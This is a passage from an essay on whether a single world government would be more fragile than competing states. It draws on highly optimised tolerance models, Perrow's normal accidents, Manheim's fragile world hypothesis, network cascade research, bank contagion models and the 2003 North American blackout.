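Hanson has since come to worry about a world government that works well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem less competent and less accountable at larger scales, so a world government of a familiar kind probably wouldn't last long. But he has also invented futarchy, a system he hopes would be far more competent. In it, people choose measurable goals, and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them.

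Suppose a world futarchy aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, but Hanson fears that cultural drift could lead the population to shrink comfortably towards extinction. By cultural drift he means changes in a society's values that competition doesn't correct when they are harmful. This government still adapts its policies effectively, so it hasn't decayed as old software does, but its goal doesn't include humanity's survival. Hanson thinks a big regional futarchy might be just what humanity needs to reach the stars if it had a long-term goal incompatible with the collapse of civilisation.

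In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak governments may have protected earlier societies by leaving much to competition, which weeded out harmful customs. More competent governments would widen the range of outcomes, because they would do harm or good faster, depending on their goals. He expects this to be highly adaptive in the long run, though perhaps after a painful transition.

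That optimism depends on having several societies with different goals. Like Sah's investment managers, they are unlikely to all choose ruin, whereas a singleton makes one choice for everyone. So the more competent a singleton's government is, the more its choice of goal matters, and the harder it is to stop if that choice is wrong.

### In power but unable to respond

Decay can make an order more likely to fall with each passing year, a pattern found in a survival analysis of premodern states. It can also leave an order secure in ordinary years but unable to withstand an unfamiliar shock. Loderer and Waelchli found signs of this second kind of decay among firms. Older firms were generally less likely to fail, but age increased the risk of failure when a whole industry was in distress.

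The economists counted an industry as distressed if its typical firm had falling sales and a stock return below −30 percent. Only about 4 percent of cases met this definition, so the result is less secure than the general decline in risk. Their explanation is that older firms specialise in what they do best and keep little spare cash. In a slump they have no other business to support them, and they struggle to sell specialised equipment because every likely buyer is in trouble too. Daepp and colleagues describe a similar theory, the "liability of obsolescence", in which specialising makes firms more efficient but more exposed to new kinds of shock.

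This kind of decay could occur without changing the overall failure rate. Suppose an extraordinary shock arrives in 1 year out of 100. A young order has a 0.5 percent chance of falling in an ordinary year and a 10 percent chance in a shock year. For an old order, the chances are 0.1 percent and 50 percent. Averaged over all years, both have about a 0.6 percent chance of falling, but the old order would look five times as safe during a century without shocks.

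When an old firm fails in a slump, other firms can serve its customers. If a singleton failed, nobody outside it could take over its work. It could keep reserves and rehearse emergencies, which would help if its rulers judged correctly what to prepare for. But the longer it prevented ordinary crises, the less its officials would learn from real ones.

A government may also fail to recognise a shock in time. Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report looming disasters because doing so comes close to dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. Yet once such a regime takes a problem seriously, it can concentrate enormous resources on it, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons the Soviet economy's top priority. A totalitarian world government might therefore deflect an asteroid, which its astronomers could report without blaming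 anyone, but miss a spreading crop disease because local officials were afraid to admit failed harvests.

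## Whether designed systems are more fragile than evolved ones

Firms that do well in ordinary years but badly in slumps fit a pattern that researchers have described in many complex systems. The more closely a system suits familiar conditions, the worse it may cope with unfamiliar ones. If this is typical of designed systems, it counts against a singleton, because one agency could impose one design on the whole world, whereas many of the arrangements among rival powers developed without a plan and lasted because they worked. But design may not be the cause, since markets and natural selection can also make a system more efficient but less safe.

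### A forest planted for the wrong sparks

In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a theory of systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well in uncertain surroundings. They illustrate it in a shorter companion paper with the same main title, using a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average fraction of the grid that still has trees afterwards. An empty square produces no timber, but it can be part of a firebreak.

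If trees are placed at random, a denser forest gives a higher yield until trees cover about 59 percent of the squares. Around that density the clumps join into one that spans the grid, so a single spark can burn much of the forest, and adding trees soon lowers the yield. Deliberate planting gives a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle assumed that most sparks would land near one corner, and had a computer add one tree at a time wherever it would raise the expected yield most. This produced compact patches separated by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

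*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best size for each patch in a continuous version of the model. In two dimensions, that size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the chance per unit area of a spark landing in the patch. Where sparks are eight times rarer, the best patch size is therefore four times as large.

Suppose a forest has two halves of equal area, and sparks are eight times as common in the west as in the east. A forester follows the formula and makes each western patch 0.5 percent of the forest and each eastern patch 2 percent. With the same total length of firebreak, she could have made equal patches of about 0.89 percent each. The table shows how much of the forest an average fire burns under each plan.

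| Where the sparks land | Patches tuned to the expected sparks | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly in the west, as expected** | 0.67% | 0.89% |
| **Evenly across the forest** | 1.25% | 0.89% |
| **Mostly in the east** | 1.83% | 0.89% |

Tuning a forest to an expected pattern of sparks cuts the losses by a quarter if the forester predicts the pattern correctly, but doubles them if the actual pattern is the reverse. Carlson and Doyle found that when sparks were spread evenly over a forest designed for a concentrated pattern, larger fires became more likely than smaller ones. A tuned forest is also sensitive to small flaws, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire spread to the next patch.

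A random forest is much less sensitive to such details, but its fires are larger on average, even though it holds fewer trees. The tuned forest is fragile in that it can lose much of its advantage when conditions change, but this doesn't make a random forest a better choice.

Large fires can occur in the tuned forest even if the forester has made no mistake, because leaving big patches where sparks are rare raises the average yield. Newman and colleagues therefore tried a more cautious design that gives extra weight to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and no fire destroyed the whole forest. They conjecture that this design would also cope better with flaws and changed spark patterns, since its largest patches are smaller. They warn that caution could lower average performance more in other models.

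These numbers aren't reliable predictions about governments, or even about forests. Carlson and Doyle say the model is at best remotely connected with forest management. In Newman and colleagues' version, raising the size threshold tenfold makes fires at or above it about 32 times rarer, compared with only about 3 times rarer in data on real forest fires.

The model also doesn't separate design from evolution. Carlson and Doyle compare their tree-planting procedure to natural selection, and they count living things among their examples of highly optimised systems. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, mentions organisms that withstand large changes in their surroundings but die easily if a microbe attacks the mechanism that protects them from those changes. Newman and colleagues suggest that blind evolution might maximise yield without guarding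 against disaster, though more cautious designs might win over long periods. An engineer can choose a cautious design before any disaster happens.

### What state planners removed

German foresters ran something close to this experiment, which the political scientist James C. Scott describes at the start of *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, they replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce of the same age to make timber easier to count and sell. The first crop grew very well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil. Later crops did much worse, and the uniform stands were more vulnerable to storms and pests. A spruce crop took about 80 years to mature, so the method had spread widely before foresters understood the damage.

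Scott thinks many state plans failed because officials simplified a society so that they could record and direct it, and in the process removed variety and local knowledge it depended on. In Tanzania between 1973 and 1976, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages. Officials often chose sites for their access to roads rather than their soil, and farmers could no longer use much of what they knew about their old fields. The planners broke up the arrangements that had produced this knowledge, which is worse than the problem Hayek described, where a planning office can't collect all the local facts.

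Scott argues that the worst disasters combined simplified official records with an excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. A singleton could have all of these, but it could also have elections and strong local organisations. Scott also regards global capitalism as a powerful force for uniformity and says states sometimes protect local variety against it. He chose cases that failed, so we can't learn from his book how often large plans fail. Some have succeeded, such as the centrally coordinated vaccination campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980.

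### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Better local knowledge might have saved some of the plans Scott describes. But in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that in certain systems even the people who know them best can't foresee every accident. He calls a system complex if its parts can interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if there is too little time or slack to stop one failure from causing another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can delay a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in predictable ways. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expects small failures to combine disastrously sooner or later. He calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, even if it rarely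 happens.

His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours in hadn't seen what the others had missed.

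Testing can't rule out such accidents because there are too many combinations of parts to test. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Engineers can ignore most of these, but only if they know which parts can affect each other. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow adds that safety devices can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex.

The most troubling part of the theory for a singleton is that tight coupling and complexity call for conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, it needs local control, because the people closest to an odd combination of small failures have the best chance of understanding it. Perrow thinks it may be impossible to have both, and he found that risky organisations were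 usually too centralised, though he grants that an immediate central response to a failure has advantages.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. In 1984 Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study these "high-reliability organisations", including power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They and their successors credit constant training, emergency drills, overlapping supervision, and informal networks that let people with the right knowledge take over in a crisis. If they are right, an organisation can be centralised in routine work and decentralised when something goes wrong. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 7 in 2015. Part of that fall reflects a smaller fleet, but even if the fleet had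 shrunk by three quarters, losses per aircraft would have fallen by about 96 percent.

A good safety record is weaker evidence against Perrow than it looks, since he expects normal accidents to be rare. If a plant has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, it has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, and according to Perrow, he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Groups within the forces had protected their own interests, and often nobody learned from the accidents.

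But Perrow's theory does not cover several well-known disasters. He says the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable, and blames them on large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. A world that prevented every such mistake would be far safer than ours, even if it still had an occasional accident like Three Mile Island.

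### The fragile world hypothesis

The risk researcher David Manheim applies similar reasoning to civilisation. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018) and a longer paper, *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is mostly about single inventions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas in Manheim's version every invention could be useful and the danger would come from people depending on more and more of them at once.

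A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellites, imported chips and remote servers, and the same server failure can stop thousands of farms. Small risks add up, as they do when many actors could each cause a disaster. A system that needs 3 parts, each failing independently 1 percent of the time, fails about 3 percent of the time, while one that needs 50 such parts fails about 39 percent of the time. Backups and substitutes lower these figures, but people may not know which backups share a supplier. Several carmakers thought they had reduced their supply risks until the Japanese tsunami of 2011 closed the only factory making a pigment they used in metallic paints.

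The claim that fragility grows depends on three assumptions. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as food or transport. Society must not become so rich that ample reserves cost almost nothing. And some weaknesses must stay hard to find. Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false. He mentions that fault-tolerant computing may improve both efficiency and robustness, and that simulation might one day make weaknesses easy to find.

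Manheim adds three conditions that must hold for growing fragility to bring down civilisation. People must be unable to return to simpler methods after a failure, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Failures must be connected, through cascades or common causes. They must also be rare enough that people build far beyond the point of safety before they see any warning.

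Manheim argues that small failures draw attention to weaknesses and lead people to pay for repairs. If engineers prevent most small failures, nobody has much reason to look for the remaining faults, and people keep adding to the system. He calls the result a "complexity overhang". When a failure comes, the system is larger and its parts are more closely connected than if it had failed earlier.

The argument holds only if the danger grows, or at least does not shrink too fast. Any constant risk, however small, makes collapse almost certain eventually. But if the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total risk over all time is less than 2 percent. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people learn to remove weaknesses faster than they add new ones. Manheim gives reasons to doubt this but no measurements of the overall trend.

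Collapse also wouldn't necessarily cause extinction. Manheim thinks some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a nearly complete failure of the food supply, although a slow collapse might give others time to find such groups and fight them for what they had. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse isn't inevitable but still deserves great concern because rebuilding advanced technology even once would be very difficult.

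### Whether the mechanism needs competition

One part of Manheim's argument depends on having separate owners. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost the firm 10 million dollars and everyone else 100 million. A backup that removes the risk costs 300,000 dollars a year. It saves the firm only 100,000 a year on average, so the firm doesn't buy it, although it would save society 1.1 million. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that buys the backup anyway may lose customers to cheaper rivals. Perrow likewise blames global competition and deregulation for pressure to run dangerous plants harder. A singleton that bore all the costs of failure could buy the backup or require the firm to buy it.

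Hidden faults, lost skills and a reluctance to spend money on disasters that haven't happened don't depend on rivals, so the rest of the mechanism could operate under either kind of order. The world's carmakers came to share one pigment factory without any planner deciding that they should, but a planner who wanted cheap paint might also have built only one. A singleton that was good at preventing small crises could even build up a larger overhang than a competitive order. Fragility of this kind arises when people seek efficiency through connections they don't fully understand. Competition is a common reason for doing that, but neither competition nor central design is required.

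Manheim thinks that limits on technological development and effective global governance could plausibly reduce the risk, which gives some support to a singleton. But policing people with bad motives wouldn't help, because nobody needs to intend the collapse. He mainly wants research funders to spend more on technologies that make systems resilient and to consider how each new technology affects the systems around it. He also recommends looking for weaknesses that are cheap to fix. Governments and companies could do much of this without a world authority, though each would be tempted to leave the cost to others.

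### Safe airliners and extinct species

Commercial aviation is the best counterexample to the idea that designed systems must be fragile. Perrow includes aircraft and the air transport system among the systems exposed to normal accidents, yet flying has become extremely safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that passengers' worldwide risk of being killed per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners are this safe because engineers planned their parts in detail and regulators checked the plans.

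Some of the improvement fits Perrow's theory, because designers removed the properties he worries about. He notes that jet engines are less complex, in his sense, than piston engines, and that air traffic became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes. But this also counts against a pessimistic reading of his work, because people were able to redesign a dangerous system while still using it.

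Airlines have also had many chances to learn. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the whole fleet, with China's acting two days before the American one. Boeing then changed the control software that had contributed to both crashes. Every aircraft of that model had the flaw, but most were intact when investigators found it. A singleton could learn this way about its railways and hospitals, because it would have many of them. But it would have only one top agency, and the singleton might not survive the failure that revealed the agency's flaws.

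Evolution has a much worse safety record than aviation. More than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are probably extinct. In the early twentieth century, a fungus from Asia killed billions of American chestnut trees, which had evolved without it and had little resistance. Markets also grow without an overall designer, and they crash. Manheim points out that competition doesn't reliably make markets more resilient, and that many are becoming more concentrated. Evolved systems also look sturdier than they are because we mostly see the ones that survived.

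The chestnut forests didn't disappear, because oaks and other trees took over much of the space. Manheim cites the ecologist C. S. Holling, who attributes the resilience of ecosystems to this kind of overlap, in which different species can do similar jobs. Software engineers, by contrast, usually replace several pieces of code that do the same job with a single piece, which is easier to maintain but makes failures more likely to happen together. Overlap is probably the best argument for evolved systems, but it helps the forest survive, not the chestnut. A competitive order might likewise survive the loss of several states, but the people in those states would suffer terribly.

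### Spare capacity, testing and revision

In the model forest, caution reduced the yield by about 2 percent. A company with a 2 percent profit margin couldn't give up that much output unless its competitors did too, but a singleton could keep reserves of food and power without losing out to a more efficient rival. Its officials might still use the reserves for something more popular, though, if they didn't expect to be blamed for a rare disaster. Rivals also sometimes keep spare capacity for reasons unrelated to disasters, as when several countries each insist on growing their own food.

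Reserves help only against the shocks they suit. Manheim warns that engineers usually build fault-tolerant systems to tolerate the faults they expect, and then trim the backups to save money. Tests can also be limited to expected faults. If the forester tested her plan only with sparks in the west, tuned patches would look better than equal ones, and more tests would only make her more confident. She would have to try sparks in the east, and it might take someone who didn't share her assumptions to suggest it. A singleton could run bold tests, such as cutting one region off from satellites for a day to see what stopped working. It would have to be careful, since a test of new safety equipment helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

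When a test or an accident reveals a flaw, people need some way to change the design. Manheim imagines two network protocols that each need the other to start. The network works for years, but after a complete shutdown engineers can't restart it unless they have kept an older version and a way to deliver it without the network. For the same reason, it is useful to keep paper records, manual controls and people who know how to use them.

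This conflicts with part of Forethought's plan for a lasting AI-run institution, which would protect its goals by resisting change. The institution could let its power stations and farms evolve while keeping its goals and highest judges fixed, but it would remain vulnerable to any flaw in those fixed parts. Even if it froze technology, a volcanic eruption or a new crop disease could expose such a flaw.

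## Whether central control stops cascades or spreads them

When an eruption or a crop disease exposes a flaw in a society's institutions, the damage depends on how far the first failures spread. Suppose each failure causes R more on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R) failures, including itself, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail.

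A small rise in connection can therefore make cascades much larger. Suppose a failure can reach 9 other parts on average, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing as a result, so R is 0.9. Adding enough links to raise the average to 9.9 would raise R to 0.99 and make the expected cascade ten times as large.

This calculation assumes that a new link doesn't make the existing ones safer. But links can also help. A factory with ten suppliers suffers less from losing one than a factory with two does.

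### Links that protect and links that endanger

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model of how fads and rumours spread, which can also describe failures. As *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) explains, each part of a network has a threshold, and it switches permanently (here, fails) once the fraction of its neighbours that have switched exceeds that threshold.

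Suppose every part fails once at least 18 percent of its neighbours have failed. If each part has five neighbours, one failed neighbour makes up 20 percent of them, so a single failure spreads through the whole network. If each part has six neighbours, one failed neighbour makes up only about 17 percent, so the failure does not spread.

In large random networks where every part fails once the same fraction of its neighbours has failed, a single failure can set off a huge cascade if that fraction is below about 1 divided by the average number of links, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). The limit is 0.25 with an average of 4 links and 0.1 with 10. Very sparse networks are safe because they consist of small separate pieces. As links increase from about one per part, the parts that a single failure can topple join into larger and larger clusters, according to *A Dynamic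 Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009). Adding links to a sparse network therefore makes it more dangerous at first, and safer again only once most parts have enough neighbours to withstand the failure of one.

The 2009 paper's simulations of networks with 10,000 parts produced cascades well inside the region where the theory rules them out. Differences between parts' thresholds also widen the range of conditions in which large cascades can occur. Failures can also start in several places at once. In the network where each part has six neighbours, a part that loses two has lost a third of them, which is far above its threshold. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) notes that real social changes involving thresholds don't always spread from one local event, although Watts assumed they did.

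Governments can behave like the parts in this model, for example by banning grain exports once enough of their trading partners have done so. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) observes that trade restrictions after a jump in food prices usually push prices up further. A singleton could forbid such bans, in effect raising every region's threshold. Rival powers could agree to do the same, but each would be tempted to break the agreement when its own people were hungry.

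### Networks that need each other

Watts's model has one network, but modern societies have many that depend on each other. A power station may need a computer server to control it, while the server needs electricity from a power station. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010).

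In the simplest version, every part of network A has one partner in network B. A part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Some parts of A fail at random, which cuts others off from A's main cluster. The partners of all these parts then fail in B, which cuts off more of B, and so on until the failures stop.

Suppose A is a large random network whose parts have k links on average, and a share p of its parts survives the first failures. If A were alone, the share S still working at the end would satisfy S = p(1 − e^(−kS)), where the term in brackets is the chance that a part has a link to the main cluster. With two networks, a part and its partner must both have such a link, so the equation becomes S = p(1 − e^(−kS))². The table gives the results for k = 4.

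| Share of A that fails at first | Still working if A is alone | Still working if A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 76% | 71% |
| **38%** | 55% | 37% |
| **39%** | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a main cluster until 75 percent of its parts have failed, but the pair collapses abruptly between 38 and 39 percent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies this sudden collapse as the main difference between isolated and interdependent networks. An official who watched only the number of working parts might think that a system with 37 percent left was badly damaged but stable, even though a slightly larger shock would have destroyed it.

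Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a structure that protects a single network can make interdependent networks more fragile. A network in which a few hubs have very many links usually survives random failures well, because most failures hit parts with few links. When two such networks depend on each other, a hub in one often depends on a part with few links in the other, and the hub fails if that part does.

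The one-to-one version exaggerates the danger for systems with backups, since a server with its own generator doesn't stop as soon as the power station does. However, a later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), works through an example in which losing one power station eventually blacks out more than half the system. The model doesn't depend on who owns the networks, so it could apply to two rival states that need each other's chips and fuel, or to two provinces of a world government that do.

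### Banks that share their losses

Whether dense connections help may depend on the size of the shock. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that borrow from each other and also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. If one bank suffers a loss and can't pay the other banks in full, they lose money too, and some may fail to pay their own debts.

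The critical size of the loss equals all the spare money in the system, n(a − v), where n is the number of banks, a is what each bank's investments normally bring in and v is what each bank owes to outsiders. Suppose ten banks have 10 units of spare money each, so the critical loss is 100, and they owe each other enough for losses to spread. The table shows how many fail, including the bank that suffers the loss.

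| How the banks lend | Loss of 60 | Loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| **Every bank lends equally to every other** | 1 | 10 |
| **Each bank lends to one other, in a ring** | 5 | 10 |
| **Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside** | 5 | 5 |

If the first bank loses 60 units, it covers 10 itself and can't pay 50 that it owes. If it owes this money to nine other banks, each loses about 5.6 units and survives. In the ring, it owes all 50 to one bank, which covers 10 and passes a loss of 40 to the next. But with a loss of 150, the fully connected banks don't have enough spare money to cover it, and all ten fail. If the banks are split into two separate groups, half of them survive.

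Even in this case, separation leaves the stricken bank's outside creditors worse off. When the loss is 150, they lose 50 if all the banks are connected, but 100 if there are two groups, because the five banks in the other group contribute nothing. Similarly, if other regions cut one off during a plague or a famine, they may be safer, but the people inside it would get less help.

If losses of 60 are common and losses of 150 are very rare, full connection prevents many failures but leaves no working bank when the rare loss arrives. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this trade-off to tying together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall together.

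The result depends on how losses spread. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when shocks pass between firms in simple proportion, as in some supply-chain models, the density of connections does not affect the risk of a large downturn. The risk then depends on whether a few firms are much more connected than the rest.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, parts of eight American states and Ontario lost power. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, and some places in the United States had no electricity for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio. At 3:05 pm, the grid there could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, but an hour later the cascade was out of control.

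Many of the first mistakes were local. FirstEnergy, which ran this part of the grid, lost its alarm software at about 2:14 pm, and its operators didn't notice. When the main server failed at 2:41, the stalled program moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None of the lines exceeded its emergency limit, and the first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. The lines shared a flaw, the untrimmed trees, but the failures were also cascading, because each lost line shifted more power onto the others. A neighbouring utility phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators dismissed the warning because their screens showed no alarm.

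Grid operators could have reduced the strain by cutting off some customers. According to the Task Force, simulations indicate that such cuts around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have saved the line whose loss began the uncontrollable phase. The investigators tried cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area the blackout eventually affected.

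Coordination failed too. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to monitor the reliability of 37 local grids, including FirstEnergy's. Its software for estimating the state of the whole network was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 4:04 pm. The software first had the wrong status for one line, and an analyst corrected this but forgot to turn automatic updates back on before going to lunch. Then a line failed in the territory of another coordinator, PJM, and MISO's software continued to treat it as working.

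MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for handling a danger near their boundary. PJM and the neighbouring utility started preparing to relieve one overloaded line without realising that another had already failed. MISO also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed its agreement, but the Task Force thinks MISO should have given orders anyway.

This is good evidence that divided authority can make a cascade worse. Ohio's power lines were part of one huge grid, but nobody had both a clear view of the danger and undisputed authority to act. The Task Force's main recommendation was to make the industry's reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. That requires an authority above the companies, but not a single operator for the whole grid. New York had a single operator for its own area, but this didn't protect it, and much of New York was in the path of the cascade.

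The same afternoon is also evidence for having several observers. After FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its system kept sending accurate data to its neighbours, and outsiders noticed the trouble before FirstEnergy did. If FirstEnergy's control room had been the only one, nobody could have phoned to warn it.

Québec kept almost all of its power. Its grid is connected to neighbouring grids mainly by direct-current links, which sudden disturbances don't cross easily. But the neighbours also can't provide instant support if Québec unexpectedly loses a power station. Like the separate groups of banks, Québec is better protected from large failures elsewhere but gets less help with small failures of its own.

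Québec shows that the number of links in a system can matter more than the number of authorities running it. A competitive order may be densely connected, as the American grid was, and suffer cascades without the benefit of central coordination. A singleton could build buffers between its regions.

### What a central authority could do in a cascade

A singleton could require every region to report to one control room, so that no danger would go unnoticed because it lay on a boundary between regions. But some of the reports would be wrong. If a computer model depends on the status of 1,000 lines, and each report is wrong 1 time in 10,000, at least one is wrong about 10 percent of the time. In MISO's case, the wrong status for one line was enough to spoil the estimate. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that no one can know the full state of the global system, and that we should therefore expect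 sudden surprises.

Knowing where to cut links is just as difficult. In the last phase of the 2003 blackout, lines and power stations disconnected automatically to avoid damage. Many of these disconnections increased the load on others, and the grid broke into several islands within about six minutes. Export bans can spread a food crisis in the same way. A central authority could plan the cuts in advance so that each island would have enough power or food on its own.

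To stop a cascade, a singleton would have to be willing to cut off a region full of its own citizens, and to do so quickly. If the number of failures doubles every hour, waiting three hours multiplies it by eight. An independent country can close its border without persuading anyone else that the danger is real. It may close too early and do needless harm, but in a plague it may also be the only country that closes in time.

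Central control has a clearer advantage in holding reserves, provided that failures don't happen everywhere at once. Suppose ten regions each have a 10 percent chance every year of a bad harvest that leaves them 10 units short. If they don't trust each other to share, each has to store 10 units, for a total of 100. A common store of 40 units would be enough unless five or more harvests failed in the same year, which would happen in about 1 year in 600 if the harvests were independent. But if a volcanic eruption ruined all ten harvests, the common store would cover only 40 percent of the shortage, while the separate stores would cover all of it.

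When supplies run out in one place, a central authority can order another region to send help, while rival governments may prefer to keep what they have. This works if the shock is small enough for the helpers to absorb. If it is larger, an order to share could ruin the helpers too, as happened with the ten connected banks. The authority would need either to judge the size of the shock early, when that is hardest, or to limit how much any region has to give.

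After a collapse, a power station and a server that need each other can't restart without help, like Manheim's two network protocols. In a competitive world, countries that escaped the collapse could provide electricity, engineers and spare parts. A singleton has no outside countries, so it would need isolated regions that could work on their own. But it could decide which hospitals and pumping stations to reconnect first, without the disputes that separate governments might have over scarce equipment.

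Restarting would be much harder after a worldwide collapse. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that people might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations have used up most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. (They add that metals would be easier to find than in the past, since survivors could take them from ruined cities.)

### When every part needs the command system

Central control can help with each of these jobs, but it also adds a system that can fail. Suppose a society has 1,000 essential parts and, without central control, R is 0.9, so a cascade involves 10 failures on average. A central command system reduces R to 0.5 and the average to 2 failures, but the system fails in 2 percent of emergencies.

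If the parts can carry on without the command system, its failure only raises R back to 0.9. The expected total is then 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 10, or about 2.2 failures, compared with 10 without central control. But if no part can work without orders from the centre, all 1,000 stop when the command system fails. The expected total is then 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 22, more than twice as many as without central control. In that case, central control would reduce expected failures only if the command system worked in more than about 99.2 percent of emergencies.

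The ability of regions to work without orders is therefore one of the most important features of a singleton's design, but a singleton might be reluctant to allow it. A region with its own electricity, food and communications can survive the failure of the centre, but it can also disobey the centre more easily. This gives rulers who fear rebellion a reason to make every region depend on them.

The command system would also depend on the regions for electricity, data and staff, much as the servers and power stations depend on each other in Buldyrev's model. It would be designed to connect closely to every part of society. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a large loss causes the most failures when it hits the bank closest to all the others through direct and indirect debts.

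Arnscheidt and colleagues find weaknesses in both kinds of order. They blame the decentralised international system for large gaps in the governance of catastrophic risk, since nobody is clearly responsible for the whole. Like Manheim, they argue that competition rewards efficiency more than resilience. But they doubt that top-down control is necessarily better, because any institution created to govern a complex system becomes part of it and may make things worse. They recommend that governments and global institutions keep backups, divide critical systems into modules, and set up central risk offices. Their paper is a conceptual framework, so it doesn't estimate how much these measures would reduce the danger.

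They also describe "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. Their example is a programme to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly. A world authority could run such a programme without the disputes that rival states would have over the right temperature. But if that authority collapsed and nobody else could continue the spraying, people would face rapid warming just after losing the institution meant to protect them.

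## Whether one order can keep independent checks inside it

Only people and institutions inside a singleton could rescue it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies, which could limit each other's mistakes much as independent states do now.

Such an ecology guards against bad regional policies and perhaps against the honest mistakes of a well-meaning centre. But Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton will turn out bad, and a bad one would have little reason to keep societies that might oppose it. Whoever checks the top agency must also notice errors that the agency misses and have the power to act on them, and variety alone doesn't guarantee either.

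### Exploring from the centre

Random variety is easy to produce, since a computer can imitate the mutations that give evolution most of its new variation. A single designer can also set up competition. To train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, Google DeepMind ran a league of competing agents with different strategies, all inside one algorithm with one overall aim.

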